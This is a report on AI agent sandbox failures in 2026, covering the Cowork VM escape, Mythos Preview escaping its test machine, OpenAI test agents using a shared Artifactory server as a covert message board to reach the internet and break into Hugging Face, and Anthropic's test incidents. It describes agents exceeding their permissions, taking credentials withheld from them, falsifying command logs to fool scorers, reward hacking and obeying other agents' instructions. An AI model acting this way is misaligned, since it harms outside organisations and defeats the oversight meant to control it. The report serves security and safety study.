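Anthropic had already used a rule of this kind in the web version of Claude Code, released in October 2025. There, a proxy handles all version control traffic and checks, among other things, that the agent sends its changes only to the branch set for that session. Such rules take much more work than a list of names, because someone has to write one for each service and the proxy has to be able to read the traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy for sandboxed commands doesn't decrypt traffic, so users who want such rules have to replace it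 with one that does.

### Security software outside the virtual machine

Cowork's isolation created a problem for companies that considered using it. Many of them install security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious behavior, such as a program suddenly opening hundreds of files. The virtual machine that contains Claude's code also blocks this software, which can detect only a single running program and none of the activity inside it.

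Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity after the fact, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. Moving sessions to the cloud does not let customers observe the work directly either, because it then happens entirely outside their computers. In both cases, customers depend on records that Anthropic's software produces, which is a drawback if monitoring is meant to check that software.

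### Mature parts and custom parts

Anthropic's engineers report that gVisor, the hypervisors and the kernel's system-call filters had been dependable, while the parts they built themselves had failed. Their main example is the allowlist proxy. Skilled attackers have tested the mature parts for years, but a new proxy has been examined only by the people who wrote it and perhaps a few reviewers. Anthropic therefore advises developers to be wary of custom components.

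The custom parts may have failed not only because of inexperience but also because their decisions depended on what each user wanted. gVisor handles system calls, and the correct way to handle them is the same for every user. The custom parts had to determine when a user has agreed to trust a folder, or whose account a file may go to, and no ready-made product can supply those answers. A team that avoided custom code wherever it could would still have to specify these rules somewhere, and would make some of the mistakes there. Anthropic's fix for the allowlist was itself another custom proxy.

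A finding from July 2026, after Anthropic had published its lessons, complicates this division. Researchers at the security firm Accomplish AI showed that an agent in a local Cowork session could read and change files across a Mac, including server keys and cloud credentials, without any prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* attributes the escape to two components. The Linux kernel, an extremely mature piece of software, had a flaw that gave code administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The link that shares files between the virtual machine and the Mac then exposed far more than the folder the user had connected.

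Anthropic had planned for an agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine. It had written that two of the six main protections were enforced from outside and would still work if this happened. The hypervisor seems not to have been breached, since the files passed through a link that was part of Cowork's own setup. That fits the lesson about custom parts, but a flaw in a mature part made the badly configured link usable.

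Accomplish AI estimated that roughly 500,000 Mac users were exposed. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, according to The Next Web, and the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, treats the issue as addressed. The move to the cloud protects people whose sessions now run there, but it does not fix the flaw for those who still run Cowork locally.

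Outside researchers found comparable weaknesses in other companies' products during 2026. For example, Miner describes trusted programs on the host that later ran files an agent had written in its sandbox (*The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, 2026). Smalley reported that an approved server could pass data on to an unapproved one (*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, 2026).

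## Spring 2026 onward: models that can find unknown flaws in a sandbox

Security researchers found these weaknesses, but by spring 2026 some language models could do similar work on their own, so a model might be able to search for flaws in the sandbox that contained it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. An unknown flaw is one that the software's developers have not discovered, so no patch exists.

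A model can become able to find such flaws without being trained specifically for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, saw attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. Developers want coding agents to have both of these abilities.

### Accidents and searches

A faulty program runs into a flaw in its sandbox only by accident. Suppose a kernel bug lets code escape only if a program makes five unusual system calls in a particular order. A clean-up script with a wrong path will almost never do that, so the bug could stay in the kernel for years without causing trouble. But a model that can do security research may guess where the weakness is, test the guess and use the result to refine it.

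The illustrative figures for Codex's tests used the same small chance of harm for every run. That assumption no longer fits a model that learns from a failed attempt, because its next attempt is more likely to succeed. If a sandbox has held ten million faulty programs, its operator has good evidence of how it handles accidents but almost none of how it would handle a deliberate search for flaws.

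Even without escaping, an agent can learn a lot about where it is. In April 2026 UK AISI reported running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite UK AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

### Shared software, slow patches and cheap attempts

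Most sandboxes rely on the same few kernels, hypervisors and container programs, so an unknown flaw in one of these may let code escape from every sandbox that depends on it. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to a speech by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An attacker needs only one flaw that lets code escape, though most of these probably would not.

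A patch protects a sandbox only after the operator installs it. Until then, it may help an attacker, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from Rapid7, a company that sells protection against attacks. The figure covers attacks in general, not just those on sandboxes, but it is still a reason for concern if an operator installs patches only once a month.

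In March 2026 UK AISI and researchers at Oxford tested whether models could break out of containers when asked to. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that the models often escaped badly configured containers but never solved the hardest tasks, and that every successful escape used a flaw that was already public.

Attempts have also become cheap. In a July 2026 analysis by UK AISI, one attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with one model and $1.19 with another, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success and would cost $8,500 with the first model or $119 with the second. The cheaper model would probably succeed less often, which would make the real saving smaller.

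The developer pays for everything an agent does inside a sandbox, including any time it spends looking for a way out, so a cap on spending also limits that search.

### The Mythos Preview test

Anthropic gave an early internal version of Mythos Preview a secured computer as its sandbox. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test. The computer's egress control was supposed to let it reach only a few chosen services, but the model gained broad access to the internet. The researcher was in a park and found out from an unexpected email.

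The model then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked, apparently to demonstrate its success. The sites were hard to find, but anyone who found one could have read how to defeat Anthropic's egress control.

The model ran on a separate, better-protected system. In this test it showed no ability to reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal services, so it had escaped the computer it was controlling but had not copied itself anywhere.

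Anthropic attributes its decision not to release the model to the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which is a broader reason than the escape. The Next Web (2026) could suggest that the escape caused the decision, because it reported the two in consecutive sentences. Anthropic also says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities, did not require the decision. It offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work. The model's reckless behavior had more influence on Anthropic's advice to those partners than on the decision. Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

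### Escape that nobody asked for

The chance that an agent escapes during an ordinary task is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The Mythos Preview test is evidence only about the second, because the model was asked to escape. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to consider what a capable model will do when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits, as well as what a criminal could ask it to do.

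During internal use at Anthropic, early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials and tried to get around sandboxes. In several cases they obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. Anthropic's automatic monitoring found attempts to bypass restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and many of these attempts failed. They were most common when a sandbox was too strict for the task or a fault had stopped the work.

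Even if only one in 10,000 outputs contained such an attempt, an agent that produced 30 outputs a minute would make one about every five and a half hours. The true rate was lower, though it would presumably be higher for an agent in an overly strict sandbox.

Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish users' tasks by unacceptable means and found no sign of a separate hidden goal. The company had done a 24-hour safety review of the first version before giving it to staff for agentic work. The review missed the worst behavior, partly because it is rare and tends to appear in long sessions. The final version behaved much better, but Anthropic does not think the tendency has disappeared.

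Models told to carry out an attack in a test can also do things they weren't asked to do. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the intrusion at Hugging Face that month also resulted from a test.

### UK AISI's network tests

UK AISI measures attack skills with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had weak protection and no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

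GPT-5.5 finished the same range later that month, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier version's success rate. In three of ten attempts, it also solved an industrial range that no previous model had solved, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in for models to find. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every run they completed.

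| Range and date of report | Model | Full successes | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones, April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
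| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. UK AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A configuration error in the range's router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step UK AISI had meant to require.

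### What this means for a well-kept sandbox

The December results don't show that the Astra models could escape from a well-kept sandbox. A company network has many machines, accounts and services, and a weak connection between any two of them may be enough for an attack to succeed. A sandbox with a patched kernel, no network access and no credentials gives a model much less to attack.

Outside testers provided more direct evidence, which Anthropic published in April. They found Mythos Preview very capable of escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations. In a harder test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

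Models have improved quickly since then. In September the testing company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, Elite, which covers the best-protected targets.

The router error makes Zero Energy a weaker test of attacks on hardened networks, but it makes the result more relevant to sandboxes. Sandbox operators make configuration errors too, as Amazon's engineers found when their supposedly offline sandboxes could reach the internet. The models found an opening that specialists had left on Zero Energy despite five months of work and a government review.

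The missing safeguards and defenders matter less for sandboxes than for company networks. Developers and testers often run models with safeguards off, as UK AISI did here, and many sandboxes have nobody watching them.

### Reasons for doubt

AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful, and calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power. Anthropic's account of the requested escape describes one success. It gives no success rate and no comparison with an older model, a human expert or ordinary security software. Readers therefore can't judge how hard the escape was, and even an average model could escape a poorly built sandbox.

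The later tests answer much of this, and it is no longer plausible that the companies invented or greatly exaggerated the ability. A government body ran the tests, and a rival company's model finished The Last Ones within weeks of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are a baseline for Zero Energy, since they show that a recent model could not easily get in. UK AISI had expected the range to last much longer, according to its chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

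The sceptics' case is stronger for attacks outside the laboratory. When models from four companies reached real systems during tests in summer 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have little reason to search for unknown flaws while old ones still work. The same is probably true of an agent in a sandbox, so an operator should fix exposed credentials and known flaws before worrying about unknown ones.

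### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic worked with Mozilla to find flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then tested whether models could exploit those flaws with the browser's own sandbox removed. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, the model exploited others, so defenders need to fix more than the flaws that are easiest to exploit.

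Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But each fix gives operators another patch to install, and a slow operator may end up with more publicly known flaws in its systems than before. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

In July 2026 UK AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Developers can do the same with a copy of a sandbox before they put an agent in the real one. Suppliers don't patch mistakes in an operator's own settings, so the operator has to find them.

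## May–July 2026: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a short piece of data, called the flag, as proof.

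OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to their investigation, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

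### The intended design

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. The agent inside might have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Separate network rules, which varied by workload, determined what the container could contact. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could browse through a service with centrally enforced limits.

Agents got packages from an internal service, so their containers didn't have to contact the public internet. OpenAI ran this service on its own machines using Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied a stored copy of a requested package or fetched one from outside. This is ordinary security practice, since one relay with a narrow job is easier to control than thousands of containers with their own connections.

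Many runs shared the same Artifactory server, and agents could both read from it and write to it. An agent in one container could leave a file there for an agent in another to find. Many runs also used the same credential, which OpenAI had issued for installing packages. METR understands that Artifactory was not specifically designed to keep its users' activity separate. Even before any agent deliberately left a message, agents could see what others were fetching.

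In Lampson's terms, Artifactory was a storage channel between the runs. It also outlasted the runs, so deleting a container did not delete what its agent had left in Artifactory. Artifactory had an internet connection because it had to fetch new packages, and runs with no connection of their own could still send requests to it.

### Warnings before the intrusion

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed but left a file behind.

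On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. Agents could use the board with just the credential that OpenAI had handed out, without exploiting a security flaw.

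By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

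On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and it continued. By the end of June, two groups of staff had seen the message board.

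The agents' traffic grew until Artifactory failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found signs of an administrator-level break-in, shut Artifactory down and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day they started a fresh copy, which also erased the messages. They stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the known route to administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

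### The intrusion

The repairs held for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the new copy of Artifactory, and later that day they set up a new message board. The research model had done part of its training while the first board and the earlier internet route existed, so erasing the messages could not undo anything it had learned from them.

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, by METR's count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

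On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine containing their sandboxes. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection, and the agent got out through Artifactory instead. Agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base outside OpenAI.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public web and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent obtained further credentials from Hugging Face's own servers, and hundreds of agents joined in within hours. That afternoon, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

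The intrusion began in the servers that process datasets uploaded by users. Because these servers routinely handle strangers' material, Hugging Face had a containment problem of its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the attack with help from language models that sort its security alerts. The company closed the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines.

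Hugging Face also wanted to use language models to analyse the agents' commands, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

The attack slowed because many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why they stopped but suspects that some outside process ended their runs, so it is unclear how much further they would have gone. Hugging Face cut off the last agents on 13 July.

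### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual account activity involving Artifactory. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's store. Just over an hour later, they escaped from a container through a publicly known kernel flaw, then gained administrator control of a research cluster. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

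On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

### The damage

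The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They modified one private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appeared to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The agents also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and its published software was clean. The reconstruction covers only the actions Hugging Face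 could recover, many of them from logs on the agents' base at Modal.

OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It saw no evidence of wider harm to those services, and Modal confirmed that the agents had not broken its isolation. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

These limits are partly due to what the agents were looking for. They could have done much more with their administrator-level access and credentials for production databases. Even with these limits, Hugging Face had to replace credentials across its systems and advised its users to replace theirs.

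### Why the controls failed

A stronger container would not have stopped the message board. The agents had permission to use Artifactory, and a message left there looked the same whether it came from a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer. Better isolation would have made the escapes of 9 and 19 July harder, but the agents had been communicating since May without escaping.

The network rules worked as OpenAI had configured them. On 9 July they blocked a direct connection, even though the agent had already gained control of the surrounding virtual machine. But they also allowed Artifactory to connect to the internet, so an agent that could control Artifactory's requests could reach the internet through it. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Cowork, where an approved service could do more than its developers had intended.

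OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July removed known flaws, but agents could still use Artifactory, a complex program with its own internet connection. Any other flaw in it could therefore be dangerous, and the agents soon found one. Before resuming the tests, OpenAI could have filled Artifactory with approved packages and disconnected it from the internet. Some tasks would then have lacked a package they needed, but that would have done much less harm than leaving a route to the internet open.

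Monitoring failed partly because people did not act on what it detected. Staff noticed the board in late May, and an alert led responders to it again on 27 June. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) judges the monitoring itself inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the test that their agents were attacking another company.

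OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, models that read the reasoning another model writes as it works, but had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may not catch a different one as early, and someone would still have to stop the run after an alert.

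A record of commands may be less trustworthy than the agents' reasoning. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of what it ran. These were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR read. Either way, a monitor needs a record that code in the sandbox cannot change.

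The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber work, because they would have blocked the test. The agents ran without Codex's standing instructions to stay within bounds and without the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding OpenAI's production harness and instructions led to a more than 100-fold drop in the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym.

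That is a large effect, but it might not have been enough on its own. If the same factor had applied to the 1,200 agents on the board, about 12 would have remained. One agent started the main board, and one found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used.

### Why adding layers may not help

Engineers use several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. Suppose a container and the network rules each fail in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of runs (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

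Now suppose that a flaw in a service both layers depend on defeats them together in 0.5% of runs. The chance that both fail becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51%. That is 51 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. These rates are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published real ones.

| Layers that each fail 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause in 0.5% of runs |
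| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1% | 1.5% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

A third layer hardly changes the last column unless it also avoids the shared cause, but halving the shared cause would cut the figure for two layers to about 0.26%. An engineer with time for only one improvement should therefore look for what the existing layers have in common.

At OpenAI, containers kept runs apart from one another and network rules kept them off the internet, but both had an exception for the same program, Artifactory.

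The agents also made failures less independent by sharing what they learned. If one agent got past a control, it could post the method on the board for hundreds of others to use, so the 1% in the calculation would hold only until the first success.

### Why the agents did it

In its July disclosure, OpenAI said the models were intent on getting the test's solutions and thought Hugging Face might have them. Hugging Face concluded the same from the agents' actions.

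METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within four hours how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

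METR's account is the better evidence of motive, because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. But METR's three investigators spent just six days at OpenAI and covered only the period up to 13 July. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR warns that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

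OpenAI traces the behavior partly to reward hacking during training. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Persistence on hard tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and its developers think some tasks are impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. The spreadsheet task of 8 May had shown the same pattern on a small scale, when an agent that could not finish its task kept trying and could reach Artifactory.

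Reward hacking does not explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. METR did not investigate the training, so that explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

Agents also accepted one another's instructions too readily. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then continued when another agent posted permission to proceed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused and called the activity unethical.

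### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from its research containers, and required every workload in that environment to run in a small virtual machine. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Its longer-term plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

The security measures require high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network limits, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach, and regularly testing the defenses with its own models. If the two sets of limits are independent, they address the weakness that Artifactory exposed. But high-risk runs may still use a shared service that supplies stored web content. In May, agents used an earlier web service of this kind to write to Hugging Face,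 so this one needs at least as much testing as the sandboxes.

Chain-of-thought monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule might also have changed the decision of 27 June, when responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

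The alignment work includes rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. For incident response, OpenAI is setting clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules most directly address the company's failure to act on the warnings it had in May and June.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and expects the new controls to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that the incident had made the controls more urgent but did not directly prompt them. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

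METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, which were outside the agreed scope. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, but METR reports that the instructions allowed the use of only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

Schneier, a security specialist, asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its creator's control. Because an agent's intentions are not its developer's, a prosecutor might find it easier to prove that OpenAI was careless than that it intended to break in. The same question soon arose about other developers, whose models had also entered real systems during tests.

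## July–December 2026: misconfigured tests elsewhere and the changes that followed

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three cases by 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test. The test machines had an unintended internet connection, so the models did not have to defeat a sandbox.

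The testing company Irregular had built the tests, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the network, and neither knew that the machines were online. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

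### Anthropic's four cases

The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September Anthropic reported that this search had found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

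| Model | Runs | How the model regarded the real systems | Main consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | Took administrator control of an outside system and read one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, but part of the exercise | Copied a company's user data and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
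| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Entered one outside system and downloaded files |

The models used basic methods and found no complex flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic first judged the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects, but is now most worried by how Mythos 5 behaved. That model spent most of its session trying to open an account on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One of these sandboxes exposed working credentials to the package.

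Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

UK AISI also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, so a check for accidental connections would not have prevented the harm.

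### How the prompt affected the models' reasoning

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed how the tests were set up. Cybersecurity tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove to a model that it has left the exercise. Claude had also read in its prompt that it could not reach the internet.

By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

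When Mythos 5 reached PyPI, it noticed signs that the site was real and wrote that a real upload would be "NOT okay". In its next step it concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026, which it took as proof of staging. When the security companies' scanners later installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. A model that reasons this way can interpret any evidence that its environment is real as evidence that the simulation is very good.

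Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems at all by showing separate copies of the model each result from the session in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, but the model had clearly said so in only 1% of its actions during the session. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt. Even an unbiased reader who had been promised a simulation would have needed more evidence to conclude that the systems were real.

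The change over the session is better evidence. Anthropic replayed the transcript, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, some 1,300 actions later, it did so in close to zero, although the model had seen more of the real internet by then.

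Anthropic also edited what Mythos 5 had just read and let it continue from there. When the edits added signs of a real internet, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, the same as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of runs.

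Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the test, because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. In reruns, the model's behaviour depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real. When Anthropic added a registration record showing an established business, the model still acted against the company about two-thirds of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

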